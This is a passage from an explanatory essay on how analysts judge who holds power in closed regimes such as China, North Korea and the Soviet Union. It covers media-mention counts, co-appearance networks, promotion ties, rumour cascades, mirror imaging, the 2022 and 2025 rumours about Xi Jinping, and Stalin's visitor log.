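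A leader who receives 20 of a newspaper's 100 mentions of people has a share of 0.2. Using shares corrects for the newspapers naming officials of all kinds more often after a new group took office. Henan's newspaper, for example, named Xi more often than it had named his predecessor, Hu Jintao, but Xi's share was no higher.

Across all the newspapers, Xi received more than five times as many mentions as his premier at the time, Li Keqiang. Hu received less than three times as many as his own premier, Wen Jiabao. Li's share was about the same as Wen's, so the wider gap came from Xi's greater publicity. The ratio was higher under Xi in every province, but the difference was statistically significant in only slightly more than half of them. Jaros and Pan therefore thought Xi had not achieved overwhelming dominance in the media during his first 18 months. They were also comparing the end of Hu's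 time in office with the beginning of Xi's, when a new leader has the most reason to seek publicity.

Automated counts still require researchers to make judgements. The software was trained on newspapers from before Xi's rise, and it often failed to recognise his unusual name. Jaros and Pan added the missing mentions with an ordinary text search, but only for Xi. Because the software found about 93% of leading politicians' names, this correction could raise a true ratio of Xi's mentions to Li's from 5 to about 5.4, which is too small a change to explain the contrast with Hu and Wen.

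The provincial newspapers may also be less independent of one another than they used to be. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025) matches leaked propaganda orders to millions of articles and finds that government-written text has become more common and more uniform under Xi. The data cover 46 newspapers, according to SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford summary of the research. If many of them print the same official text, a researcher who counts each one separately is mistaking copies of one source for independent evidence.

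### Co-appearance networks

Network analysis adds the relations between leaders, which a count of names leaves out. Suppose that a Ruler, a General, a party Secretary and a Minister attend five events (an invented example):

1. Ruler, General, Secretary
2. Ruler, General, Secretary
3. Ruler, General
4. Ruler, Minister
5. Secretary, Minister

The table counts the events that each pair attended together.

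| | Ruler | General | Secretary | Minister | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | – | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| General | 3 | – | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Secretary | 2 | 2 | – | 1 | 5 |
| Minister | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 2 |

The total in the last column is the simplest measure of centrality, or how well connected somebody is. The General and the Secretary tie on 5. A more refined measure gives extra credit for appearing with well-connected people. It multiplies the number of events shared with each person by that person's total, then adds the results. The General scores 3 × 6 + 2 × 5 = 28, and the Secretary scores 2 × 6 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 24. Repeating this step with the new scores until their proportions stop changing gives eigenvector centrality. If the Ruler's score is set at 100, the General has 95, the Secretary 86 and the Minister 38. The General ranks above the Secretary because he shared more events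 with the Ruler.

To count shared appearances among hundreds of officials, a computer starts with a table X that has a row for each person, a column for each event, and a 1 wherever that person attended that event. Multiplying X by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives the number of events every pair attended together.

Large events can dominate the results. *Shaking hands in public* (Keller 2015) uses a database of over 19,000 appearances by Chinese officials between 2003 and 2014. One entry, for a 2009 Central Committee meeting, listed 151 people, which makes 11,325 pairs who may not have spoken to each other. Keller dropped every event with more than 23 participants, to exclude gatherings of the whole Politburo as well. This removed only 229 events.

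Keller then tested whether a central authority decides who appears with whom. Such an authority would send out people with the same rank or expertise together, such as generals to watch a military exercise. It would have no reason to bring members of a faction together more often than would happen by chance, since visible factions make the party look divided. She found that rank and expertise mattered, but so did factional ties, especially around leadership changes and during Xi's anti-corruption campaign. An analyst who sees two officials together should therefore first check whether their jobs explain it.

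North Korea has fewer public events to count, but its news agency names the people who accompany the leader on inspections of factories and army units. In *Assessing the leadership transition in North Korea*, Ishiyama (2014) built networks from 256 appearances by Kim Jong Il between 1997 and 2011 and from Kim Jong Un's inspections in 2012. Generals were closest to Kim Jong Il until 2002. After that, several of his most frequent companions were linked to his brother-in-law, Jang Song Taek. Ishiyama classed Jang as a moderate because he was thought to tolerate markets and favour better relations with the West.

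If the companions had been setting policy, North Korea should have become more moderate. Ishiyama reports that it instead continued its nuclear weapons program, dismantled many of its markets and in 2009 wiped out people's savings with a currency reform. He suggests that outside threats and fear of collapse pushed the moderates into harsher policies. But the companions may also have had little influence, or the labels may have been wrong, and the network analysis does not show which explanation is right.

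Appearing less often with Kim Jong Un in 2012 was a poor guide to who would be purged. Jang's appearances with him did decline that year, and the regime executed Jang in December 2013, but Ishiyama published his analysis after the execution. He also describes three other men, Kim Ki Nam, Ri Myong Su and Hyon Chol Hae, as marginalised. Ri became chief of the general staff in 2016, and Kim Jong Un helped carry Hyon's coffin in 2022.

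The official lists create further problems. Early in 2012 the news agency reported that Kim Jong Un had inspected several military sites without companions. Ishiyama thinks this highly unlikely and suspects that the agency wanted Kim to look independent. Kim Jong Un's entourages also averaged 6.78 people, against 4.61 for his father's. A group of seven contains 21 pairs and a group of five only 10, so the new network would have looked denser even if nobody's relationships had changed. The choice of events also matters. Goldring and Ward analysed 1,573 leadership events under Kim Jong Il from 1994 to 2011, about six times as many as Ishiyama.

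Adding up ties over a long period can make a brief episode look permanent. *Statement networks* (Chowdhury, Saquib and colleagues, 2018) linked people whom a Bangladeshi newspaper mentioned together in reports of what somebody had said. The network never dropped a tie, so a few reports in the 27th month were the main reason nine politicians formed the most tightly connected group at the end of 38 months.

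Most of these studies also assume from the start who the leader is. Kim Jong Il is at the centre of Ishiyama's network because every event in it is one of Kim's inspections. Such data can show who had access to him, but they would look the same if his companions were giving him instructions.

### Ties and promotions

Promotions are usually better evidence of power than appearances, but studying them requires a way to identify patrons and clients without relying on gossip. In *Moving Beyond Factions* (2016), Keller compared methods for inferring ties among Chinese leaders from public data and concluded that having worked together was the best indicator. Researchers can improve this indicator by counting how often two people worked together or checking whether one was promoted during that time. This supports the rule that living in the same city doesn't count as a tie.

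In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) used the biographies of Chinese Central Committee members to test whether such ties affected rank. They found that ties to various top leaders helped, as did education and the revenue that a province collected. They found no evidence that faster economic growth brought a higher rank at any party congress of the reform era, although a popular theory held that the party promoted provincial officials who produced it.

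Outsiders could use the same kind of test to learn something about who rules. In an invented example, 30 of 100 officials who once worked with a certain leader win promotion, compared with 45 of 300 who never worked with him, so his former colleagues are twice as likely to rise. If this holds among officials of similar age, education and experience, he probably has some power over appointments. A figurehead's former colleagues should have no such advantage, unless they also worked with the person who makes the appointments. This exception is a serious limitation, because a figurehead and the person behind him have often spent years in the same offices.

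Some ties between officials are indirect. A client's own client may seldom meet the patron, and an official may have links to two rivals. In *Who Are in Charge, Who Do I Work With*, Huhe and Gallop tried to account for this using about 10,000 appearances by more than 200 Chinese leaders from 2013 to 2017. Their model places officials on an imaginary map, where two officials are close together if they appear with the same people more often than their general level of activity would suggest, even if they seldom appear with each other.

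They checked the map against a separate measure, seats on the "leading small groups", which are informal bodies that coordinate policy across the party and government. The number of times two officials appeared together only weakly predicted who got seats. An official's total appearances did much better, and closeness on the map did best. These seats matter, particularly under Xi, who has relied on the groups to push through his policies. But holding a seat doesn't show whose view prevailed in the meeting.

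### Scores of personal rule

Political scientists also combine several signs into one score for how far a ruler dominates his regime. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *How Dictatorships Work*, used eight indicators for dictatorships around the world, including whether the ruler personally controls the security services, chooses the party's executive committee and has created his own paramilitary force. Gandhi and Sumner (2020), in *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies*, built another score that can change from year to year. *The New Kremlinology* (Baturo and Elkink, 2021) traces the growth of personal rule in Russia through patronage, weakened institutions, media attention and Putin's hold on office.

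A score of this sort usually comes from a latent-variable model, where "latent" means hidden. The model assumes that nobody can observe personal power directly, but that each visible sign becomes more likely as that power increases. Suppose that a ruler's personal power can be weak, middling or strong, and that each level is equally likely at first. The table gives invented chances of seeing each of three signs at each level.

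| Sign | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the security service himself | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Chooses the party's executive | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Has his own armed guard | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The chance that a ruler controls the security service and chooses the executive but has no guard is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.019 for a weak ruler, 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.192 for a middling one, and 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.405 for a strong one. Dividing each figure by their sum gives a ruler with this combination a 3% chance of being weak, 31% of being middling and 66% of being strong. If weak counts as 0, middling as 0.5 and strong as 1, his average score is 0.81. The uncertainty range runs from 0.5 to 1, because there is a 97% chance that he is at least middling. Real models use a continuous scale and also estimate the percentages in the table from how the signs occur together in many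 regimes.

The range is too narrow if the signs are not independent. Suppose the researcher saw that the ruler controlled the security service and assumed from this that he also chose the executive. The second sign then adds nothing, and removing it raises the chance that the ruler is weak from 3% to 11%.

A more basic problem is that experts must judge whether the ruler "personally controls" the security service, and in a closed regime they may have to infer this from the same line-ups and appointments that Kremlinologists use. If most experts wrongly believe that a ruler is dominant, the model will give him a high score with a narrow range, because it measures how well their answers agree and cannot detect an error they share.

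*Linked Multi-Modal Data on Russian Domestic and Foreign Policy Speeches* (Blinova, Emuru and colleagues, 2026) presents 19,396 speeches in Russian and 15,610 in English from the websites of the Kremlin and the foreign ministry, each linked to its photographs. A language model sorted the speeches and photographs into topics, which an expert on Russia then labelled. The Russian and English versions of a speech sometimes differ, so researchers can now look for passages that officials left out for one audience. Blinova and colleagues did not try to estimate anybody's power, and they suggest using the data to study policy priorities and for forecasting.

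### The validation problem

To validate a measure of power, researchers must compare it with other evidence of who has power. Jaros and Pan checked whether the people provincial newspapers mentioned most were the kind they expected. Xi came first and Hu second. Mao Zedong, dead for more than 30 years, came third, ahead of both premiers. The tennis player Li Na ranked above every member of the Politburo Standing Committee except the top leaders and their premiers. Jaros and Pan explain that the party likes to associate itself with historical leaders and national heroes. That is probably true, but it means the list measures whom the party wants to celebrate, and they acknowledge that publicity and power do not always go together.

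Leaders can also hold power without publicity. Keller recalls Deng Xiaoping's 1992 tour of southern China, which he made in retirement to revive economic reform. *People's Daily* took about a month to pick up the local reports. A count of its headlines in those weeks would have ranked Deng below officials whose policies he was about to defeat. The China Media Project argues that power "does not bypass the press; it seizes it", and Deng's views did eventually reach the paper, but a headline count would have shown his influence only after he had won.

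A high headline count is especially weak evidence that a ruler is not a figurehead, because the people behind a figurehead want him to look powerful. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of dominant rulers and 90% of figureheads lead the headlines by a wide margin. If an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the ruler is a figurehead, a wide lead lowers that chance only to 9.5%, whereas the lack of one would raise it to 18%. Xi's large lead in 2025 is therefore good evidence that nobody had openly replaced him, but much weaker evidence that he was still getting his way in private.

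These measures can be tested on a regime whose archives have since opened, to see whether they pick out the figureheads. Keller planned to include Soviet appearances from 1972 to 1979, but her 2015 paper gives results only for China. The Kremlin's speech archive is a simpler example. Most of its speeches are by the president of the time, so the main speaker from 2008 to 2012 is Medvedev, even though Putin, then prime minister, had the final say over who would be the next president.

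## How rumour, mirror imaging and planted signals mislead regime watchers

Headline counts are based on what newspapers printed, but much of what outsiders hear about closed regimes is rumour. A false rumour can spread widely even if everyone who repeats it is honest and careful.

### How careful observers come to repeat an error

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes one way this happens, the informational cascade, in which it makes sense for a person to copy the people before him and ignore his own evidence. In the model, people decide in turn whether to do something, such as plant a new kind of corn. Each person has one private piece of evidence and can see what the earlier people decided, but not why.

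The model can also describe observers who report in turn on whether a ruler has lost power. Suppose he hasn't, all the observers initially think the chances are even, and each one's private evidence is right 60% of the time. The first observer reports what his evidence suggests, so he is wrong 40% of the time. If the second observer's evidence agrees with his report, she repeats it. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and she tosses a coin. The probability that both have wrong evidence is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The probability that only the first has wrong evidence and the coin makes the second follow him is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12. The first two reports are therefore both wrong 28% of the time.

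The third observer may have good evidence that the ruler is secure, but he has also seen two reports that the ruler has fallen. The first report reflects a piece of evidence and the second probably does too. Together they outweigh his own evidence, so he also reports that the ruler has fallen. The fourth observer learns nothing from his report, because he would have said the same whatever his evidence was. She is therefore in the same position as he was, and so is everyone after her.

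If the first two observers disagree, the process starts again with the next two. In the long run, the observers settle on the wrong answer about 37% of the time (0.28 ÷ 0.76) and the right one 63% of the time, which is barely better than one observer working alone. If 101 observers had pooled their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 98% of the time.

Cascades are also fragile, because a claim repeated by a thousand people may rest on one or two pieces of evidence. A little new public information can make people start using their own evidence again. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' examples, 1,000 people decide in turn, and each person's private evidence is right 75% of the time. The chance of ending up in the correct cascade is 81% with no public releases of information and 98% with about ten along the way.

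The model doesn't fully explain rumours of coups. Coups are rare, so a sensible observer might start with a probability of 5% rather than 50%. Two pieces of evidence that are each right 60% of the time would raise that only to about 11%, which is too low for him to report a coup. Some of the people who spread such rumours must therefore be forgetting how rare coups are, or have other motives, such as attracting viewers.

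Observers may also have the same wishes. Rumours of Xi Jinping's overthrow usually feature retired leaders from the more relaxed years before him, according to *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung et al., 2025), an assessment of his position for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. The paper suggests that these stories express nostalgia for that period, since a younger challenger would be a more credible threat. People who want the same outcome are likely to make the same mistakes, whereas the model assumes that their mistakes are independent.

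### One source counted several times

In an information cascade, later observers have their own evidence but ignore it. Circular reporting can begin with even less evidence, when several outlets repeat one claim and an observer counts them as separate sources.

Suppose a report of a ruler's fall is three times as likely if he has fallen as if he hasn't. Three independent reports would raise a 10% suspicion to 75%. If all three came from the same informant, they would raise it only to 25%.

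Intelligence agencies make this mistake too. *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program* (Petersen, 2017) recounts a presidential commission's findings on American intelligence about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The steady flow of intelligence to the president gave the impression that many reports agreed, when very few sources were behind them. Secrecy makes the problem harder to notice, because readers who don't know their informants' names can't tell when they are relying on the same person.

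One story about Xi shows how a claim can grow as it spreads. According to Ajirotutu and colleagues, it began with a Nikkei Asia report, based on an anonymous party insider, that retired leaders had criticised Xi's policies at a private meeting in the summer of 2023. Other outlets then claimed that former leaders Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao and two other elders were working together to unseat him. By June 2025 a YouTube channel was claiming that they had succeeded and that he would have to resign. The original report is somewhat plausible, although the elders may only have been offering advice. The later versions added no credible evidence, and for the final one to be true, four men over 80 with no apparent control over the army or police would have had to overthrow him.

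### Mirror imaging

Mirror imaging means assuming that foreign leaders reason as the analyst would. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's main estimates in 1962, said that the agency missed the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba "because we could not believe Khrushchev would make such a mistake". An analyst who says that a move would make no sense for a foreign leader may not know what that leader wants or fears.

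Saddam Hussein destroyed Iraq's stocks of chemical and biological weapons but went on behaving as though he might still have them. To Western analysts this looked like proof of hidden weapons, because they assumed that a leader with nothing to hide would let inspectors in and get the sanctions lifted. The American investigation after the 2003 invasion found that Saddam still feared Iran and believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in its war with that country. He also believed that American worries about them had kept the US Army out of Baghdad in 1991, so it seemed useful to him to look as if he still had weapons.

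Analysts had also looked for a strategy when Saddam was mostly improvising. Assuming that a foreign leader must have a coherent plan is an easily missed form of mirror imaging. Kremlinologists are especially prone to it because they tend to think that every change in a line-up has a purpose.

However, knowing more about Saddam might not have led analysts to the right answer, because the evidence suggested that Iraq had weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whose study of the failure Petersen discusses, thought that analysts who made no errors of method would still have judged that Iraq probably had them, though with much less certainty.

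Petersen (2003), in *The Challenge for the Political Analyst*, advises analysts to learn their own country's biases, the other country's history as its schools teach it, and how people there acquire and use power. He points out that people without the top post have often held the real power in China and Japan. At one time Deng Xiaoping's only title was honorary chairman of the national bridge association. This is a useful correction for an American who assumes that the president must be in charge, but an analyst who expects a hidden ruler may imagine one. Petersen also uses a Chinese proverb about not making soldiers out of good men to help explain tension between the army and civilians. That seems like weak evidence, since a country with thousands of proverbs will have one that fits most theories.

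### What a regime can withhold, script or let circulate

Outsiders also have to allow for a regime that knows they are watching. It can withhold information. General He Weidong disappeared in March 2025, and by late July the Chinese authorities still had not acknowledged it. It can script an event and choose which pictures to release. A regime can also let a rumour circulate that its censors could have deleted, perhaps to see who repeats it or to make later, truer stories look equally silly.

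Sometimes a regime creates the source. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police ran a fake monarchist underground, known as the Trust, which told exiles and Western intelligence services that it had supporters throughout the Soviet state. The exiles were eager to believe it. When Andropov became general secretary in 1982, Western newspapers reported that he spoke English, enjoyed American novels and collected Glenn Miller records. Few of the reporters had met anyone who knew him well, and some observers suspected that the KGB, which he had run for 15 years, had spread these stories to make him seem liberal. Nobody has proved it, and ordinary gossip could have produced the same stories.

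A ruler's rivals can plant signals too. Ajirotutu and colleagues suggest that an anonymous rumour is a low-risk way for a challenger to test opinion. If it catches on, he learns where he might find supporters, and if it doesn't, nobody knows he started it. So even a false rumour could be evidence of discontent. But a rumour from somebody who only wants viewers would look much the same to an outsider.

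Before giving weight to a scripted sign, an observer should ask whether the people who control it would have produced it no matter who held real power. A televised meeting or a place at the top of the news does little to distinguish a dominant ruler from a figurehead. The arrest of a general is better evidence because it is hard to fake for long and someone powerful has to lose by it.

Suspecting deception can itself mislead. Jervis found that analysts had treated Iraq's efforts to hide things as proof that it was hiding weapons, a hypothesis they should have tested. Similarly, a person who believes that Xi has secretly fallen can dismiss every public appearance as staged, but his absences don't support a theory that no appearance could count against.

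### The claim that Xi had lost power in 2025

In late May and early June 2025, Xi was out of public view for about two weeks. Commentators linked his absence to purges in the army. The Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces, had shrunk from seven members to four, including Xi, its chairman. The missing men included He Weidong and Miao Hua, the army's head of political work, both of whom had risen under Xi. On 30 June the Politburo discussed new rules for the party's central decision-making and coordinating bodies, and according to China Heritage, some people suggested the rules would limit Xi's power.

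In the boldest version of the story, Zhang Youxia, the senior general on the commission, had taken control of the army. The Pacific Research Institute (2025), an American think tank, wrote that Zhang "looks to be in charge". NTD's *All Eyes on Beijing's Annual Reshuffle of Military Chiefs* quoted the commentator Tang Jingyuan as saying that Xi might still lead in name but had lost the army, and that Zhang's people were replacing the officers he had purged. This claim that Xi had become a figurehead met Dahl's requirement of naming who supposedly held real power.

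Its supporters were less clear about when Zhang had taken over. Chinascope's summary of their case gave two possible dates. One was July 2024, when a rumour spread that Xi had suffered a stroke. The other was April 2024, when talk of his wife joining the commission stopped and one of his allies left a key military post. Since they could not date the supposed takeover to within three months, they probably had no source who had witnessed it.

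The sources were also fewer than they looked, and all were outside commentators rather than witnesses. Tang had originally spoken to the Epoch Times, which belongs to the same media group as NTD. The Pacific Research Institute found "substantial corroboration" for the rumours and quoted a retired US Air Force general who said that Zhang had isolated Xi. The scholar Willy Lam, whose claim was milder, also appeared in two places. Lam (2025), in *Xi Jinping's Central Position in Official Media Starts to Erode*, wrote that Xi's power might be waning but was still unassailable, and Asia Sentinel's *Analysts Speculate Xi is Losing Power* reported his view that Xi would increasingly become a figurehead over the next several years.

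The most careful reply came from Ajirotutu and colleagues in late July, in the same journal that had published Lam a month earlier. They judged that Xi was still dominant and called most of the rumours "provably false". He was still chairing meetings and receiving foreign leaders, none of his main policies had changed direction, and the front-page counts did not show the decline some had claimed. His use of written instructions in place of some meetings could mean he was delegating as he got older.

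But Ajirotutu and colleagues took some of the evidence seriously. The authorities had purged at least 45 people in the army and the arms industry since 2023, and 17 of them were operational commanders, who have fewer opportunities for corruption than supply officers. The garrison that protects Beijing had been without a commander since March, its longest gap since the early 1960s. The police ministry had lost two vice ministers in July. Ajirotutu's team could not tell whether Xi was directing the struggle in the army or reacting to it.

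One part of their argument is weaker than it looks. They thought the propaganda system would probably be the last place to show a power struggle involving Xi, so his strong position in the newspapers was poor evidence of whether he controlled the army.

The claim that the purges were aimed at Xi also depended on mirror imaging. People who made it assumed that a ruler protects those he has promoted, as a Western president usually would. But Stalin promoted Nikolai Yezhov to run the secret police and then had him shot, and Mao turned against two of his presumed successors. The loss of He and Miao was consistent with either a revolt against Xi or a suspicious Xi who had stopped trusting them.

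### Zhang's fall

The purges continued around the Central Committee meeting of October 2025, when nine officers, including He and Miao, lost their posts. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced that Zhang himself and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, were under investigation. Of the four men on the commission the previous summer, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who oversaw army discipline, were left.

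Zhang's fall is very hard to reconcile with the claim that he controlled the army and Xi was his figurehead. It is much less informative about the milder claim that Xi's power was slipping. In the invented figures below, the second column gives the probability of each hypothesis in July 2025, and the third gives the chance that Zhang would fall within six months if that hypothesis were true.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of Zhang's fall | After |
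|---|---|---|---|
| Xi is dominant | 60% | 15% | 79% |
| Xi is weakened but still stronger than any general | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Zhang controls the army | 20% | 2% | 4% |

The news almost eliminates the third hypothesis but barely changes the second. A weakened Xi might well have gone after Zhang because he felt threatened.

The rumours may have had some basis even though Zhang fell. Erickson (2026) argues in *Zhang Youxia's Road(s) to Removal Under Xi* that Zhang's power and connections had become too threatening to Xi. If so, the commentators were right that Zhang was unusually powerful but wrong about who would win. Zhang could also have been stronger than Xi for a few months and then lost, but anyone who argues this now needs to explain what changed. The talk of Zhang as the real ruler could even have made Xi more suspicious of him, though there is no public evidence for this.

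Outsiders disagree about why he fell. Erickson lists three grounds on which Xi removes officers: corruption that harms readiness for war, building a rival network, and failing to meet his goals or questioning them. The official charge against Zhang fits the first, but Erickson thinks the other two explain the case better. In China Brief, K. Tristan Tang traced the purge to differences between Zhang and Xi. Marine Corps University collected the explanations in the Western press, including a Wall Street Journal report that Zhang and Liu were suspected of leaking nuclear information to the United States. If Zhang resisted Xi's plans and lost, his fall would be a conflict case in Xi's favour, but a general who leaked secrets could fall under any ruler.

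The Lowy Institute published *Purging the generals confirms Xi's absolute power*, but China Leadership Monitor describes absolute party control over the army as elusive even for Xi at the height of his power. Both can be partly right. Xi seems able to remove any officer he likes, but after more than a decade of choosing generals he still hasn't found a group he trusts, and dismissing commanders doesn't ensure that their replacements will fight well or report honestly.

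### The coup rumour of September 2022

An earlier rumour about Xi collapsed much faster. In mid-September 2022 he returned from a summit in Uzbekistan and stopped appearing in public. Zhao Lanjian, a Chinese journalist living abroad, posted that airlines had cancelled huge numbers of flights. Jennifer Zeng, a Chinese writer in the United States, shared a video of military vehicles supposedly heading for Beijing. On 24 September the Indian politician Subramanian Swamy asked on Twitter whether Xi was under house arrest, and Indian news outlets picked up the story. Some posts named General Li Qiaoming as the new ruler.

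Swamy's question added no evidence, but it brought the rumour to a much larger audience. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a cascade can start after a single decision if others believe the person who made it is better informed than they are. A well-known person can have this effect even without special knowledge.

The evidence had ordinary explanations. China still required arriving travellers to quarantine, which could account for Xi's absence. Airlines often cancelled flights during the pandemic, and a column of trucks could have been going anywhere. On 27 September state television showed Xi visiting an exhibition in Beijing, and the rumour soon died. A month later he began his third term as party leader.

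The 2022 rumour that Xi was under arrest was easy to refute because he appeared in public at an exhibition. By 2025 the rumour was that he had lost power but could still appear in public, so another appearance would not have settled the question. The 2025 version also had better evidence, since the purges and the empty posts were real.

### Checks that would have helped

An observer can avoid much of this by writing down in advance what each hypothesis predicts and by when. Someone who believed in July 2025 that Zhang controlled the army could have predicted that his allies would fill the empty posts in Beijing by the following summer and that nobody would investigate him. Ajirotutu and colleagues partly did this by listing signs for three scenarios. If Xi stayed dominant, they expected purges to continue, especially in the army. If he fell or became a figurehead, they expected a successor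 to rise suddenly, the state media to change tone sharply, and close allies such as Wang Huning, the party's chief ideologist, to disappear. However, they set no dates, and continued purges would also have fitted their middle scenario, in which Xi was weaker but still in office.

In *What I Learned in 40 Years of Doing Intelligence Analysis*, Petersen recommends asking what evidence is missing that one would expect to see if one's theory were right. He also suggests treating all sources as opinions. For each claim, the observer should find out who said it first and whether that person could have known. In *Making the Analytic Review Process Work*, Petersen (2005) adds that a report should distinguish between direct and indirect knowledge, and that reviewers should ask what else a development might suggest.

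Analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), combines several of these checks. Heuer, a CIA veteran, wanted to stop analysts from picking a favourite theory and collecting support for it. The analyst lists all the reasonable hypotheses, compares each piece of evidence with every one, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The table applies this method to Xi.

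| Evidence | Xi dominant | Xi weakened | Zhang controls the army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week absence | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| New rules for party bodies | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Purge of officers who rose under Xi | Possible | Fits | Fits |
| No change in Xi's main policies | Fits | Possible | Possible |
| No commander for the Beijing garrison | Possible | Fits | Counts against |
| Zhang under investigation, January 2026 | Fits | Possible | Counts against |

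The first two rows don't help us choose between the hypotheses, although commentators relied on them heavily. The garrison was a more useful clue. A general who had just taken over the army would probably want his own man commanding the troops around the capital, so the garrison's four months without a commander were already some evidence in July 2025 that Zhang had not taken over.

The method can't correct a bad judgement about what belongs in a cell. An analyst who believes that rulers always protect their allies would write "counts against" under a dominant Xi in the third row. Analysts may also be tempted to add up the table's entries as if every row were independent and equally important. Sheen (2022), in *Review of Sensemaking*, reproduces comments in which a reviewer says that the method has been tested and isn't very valuable for analysts beyond the novice level. This secondhand remark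 seems plausible, since an experienced analyst may already make these comparisons. The table still lets other people see the analyst's judgements and dispute them one at a time.

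## The Soviet record, checked against the opened archives

For most closed regimes, nobody can check analysts' judgements against internal records. The Soviet Union is the main exception because Russia opened part of the party and government archives after the Soviet collapse in 1991. Historians can now compare what outsiders inferred about the leaders with what the leaders wrote and decided.

### What opened and what stayed closed

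Historians gained four main kinds of record:

- The Politburo's protocols, which list who attended, the agenda and the decisions. As Rees, in *Leaders and Their Institutions*, points out, they don't say who took which side.
- Transcripts of Central Committee meetings. Speakers could edit their remarks afterwards and sometimes reversed the meaning, but History News Network's *The Treasure Trove of the Soviet Archives* explains that the party also kept the uncorrected versions.
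- Stalin's letters to his deputies Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, mostly from his long summer holidays between 1930 and 1936. After that the men increasingly used the telephone, so this source thins out just as the Great Terror begins.
- The log of visitors to Stalin's Kremlin office.

In 2003, according to the Hoover Institution, visiting Russian archivists revealed 31 word-for-word records of Politburo meetings, made between 1923 and 1938. Rees had believed that none existed. The transcripts have their own distortions. Stalin deleted about half of his remarks from the record of a November 1932 meeting and inserted a long speech praising his regime. Mikhail Kalinin told his colleagues that they could speak more freely without a transcript.

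Much of the archival record remained closed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow's Archives* reported in 1996 that President Yeltsin still controlled the archive with the Politburo's files and the leaders' personal papers. A new law had also let the ministries keep their own records, including those of the KGB and the army. Researchers complained that they could no longer see documents they had handled in 1992. The party's role is therefore much better documented than that of the police and the army, even though both mattered a great deal in 1953 and 1957.

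### The log of Stalin's visitors

The log gives visitors' names and the times of their meetings. Wheatcroft (2004), in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, used it to calculate how much of Stalin's office time each man shared:

access = hours the visitor spent with Stalin ÷ all the hours Stalin spent with visitors.

Between 1930 and 1953 Stalin received visitors for 10,668 hours, and Molotov was there for 8,169 of them, or 77%. The table gives the figures for four separate years. A dash means the man was not among Stalin's eight most frequent visitors that year.

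| | 1933 | 1937 | 1943 | 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin's hours with visitors | 589 | 828 | 669 | 94 |
| Molotov | 82% | 87% | 81% | 92% |
| Kaganovich | 76% | 49% | – | 75% |
| Voroshilov | 30% | 55% | 31% | 16% |
| Nikolai Yezhov | – | 66% | – | – |
| Malenkov | – | 10% | 72% | 97% |
| Beria | – | – | 64% | 94% |

These figures often don't match official rank. Yezhov, who ran the secret police during the Terror, was only a candidate (non-voting) member of the Politburo in 1937, yet he saw more of Stalin than anyone except Molotov. Malenkov and Beria did not become full members until 1946. Voroshilov's share had fallen to 9% by 1945, but he kept his seat. An outsider who ranked the leaders by their Politburo status in 1943 would have put Voroshilov above Malenkov, who had more than twice as much access to Stalin.

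A leader's share could also rise while his logged time with Stalin fell. Malenkov's share rose from 74% in 1942 to 97% in 1951, but his hours fell from nearly 750 to about 92. The log leaves out telephone calls, Stalin's holidays and his dinners with colleagues at his country house. Even the number of visitors is uncertain. Wheatcroft counts about 2,800 people from 1930, and Rees counts more than 7,000 from 1924. The six extra years probably can't explain the gap, but it shouldn't much affect the shares of the leading men, because they came so often.

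The more serious limitation is that the log, like the records of Kim Jong Il's inspections, shows who had access to the ruler but not whether anyone could overrule him. Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning, was present for 71% of Stalin's hours with visitors in 1948, but he lost his posts the following year, and Stalin later had him shot.

### Whether moderates restrained Stalin in the 1930s

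Boris Nicolaevsky was the best-known source for the view that Stalin had to reckon with moderates in the Politburo. He described it as split between liberals and hard-liners from 1930, with Stalin often in the middle. In 1932 Stalin supposedly demanded Martemyan Ryutin's execution for his anti-Stalin programme and the Politburo refused, which would make this a conflict case that Stalin lost.

The evidence at the time was a secondhand account published in exile, Nicolaevsky's *Letter of an Old Bolshevik*, which the New York Review of Books placed "somewhere between the living of history and the writing of it". Many outsiders understandably took it seriously, since its author plainly knew things about the party that few others did. Dewar (1951), in *Assassins at Large*, thought it bore signs of authenticity.

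The documents don't support the claim that Stalin's Politburo was divided into liberal and hard-line factions. Rees found no evidence of such factions after 1930 and concluded that the Politburo never checked or thwarted Stalin. Molotov and Kaganovich argued with him about evidence and technical details, but they tried to work out what he wanted and did not contradict him. No one has found proof of the supposed plot to replace him with Kirov at the 1934 party congress.

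The leaders did quarrel, mostly on behalf of their departments. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, was on very bad terms with Molotov and with the head of planning, Valerian Kuibyshev. In 1931 Stalin complained that Ordzhonikidze kept using the Politburo to overturn earlier decisions, which would turn it into a rubber stamp for the ministries. Stalin worried about losing real authority to better-informed subordinates, much as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict, but these subordinates were not a moderate opposition.

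The lack of evidence makes a strong case against a standing group of moderates, because if a faction had regularly blocked Stalin, his letters should contain some trace of it. The case against the Ryutin story is weaker. A single refusal in conversation could easily have left no trace, since the protocols record only decisions, and Ryutin did escape execution until 1937.

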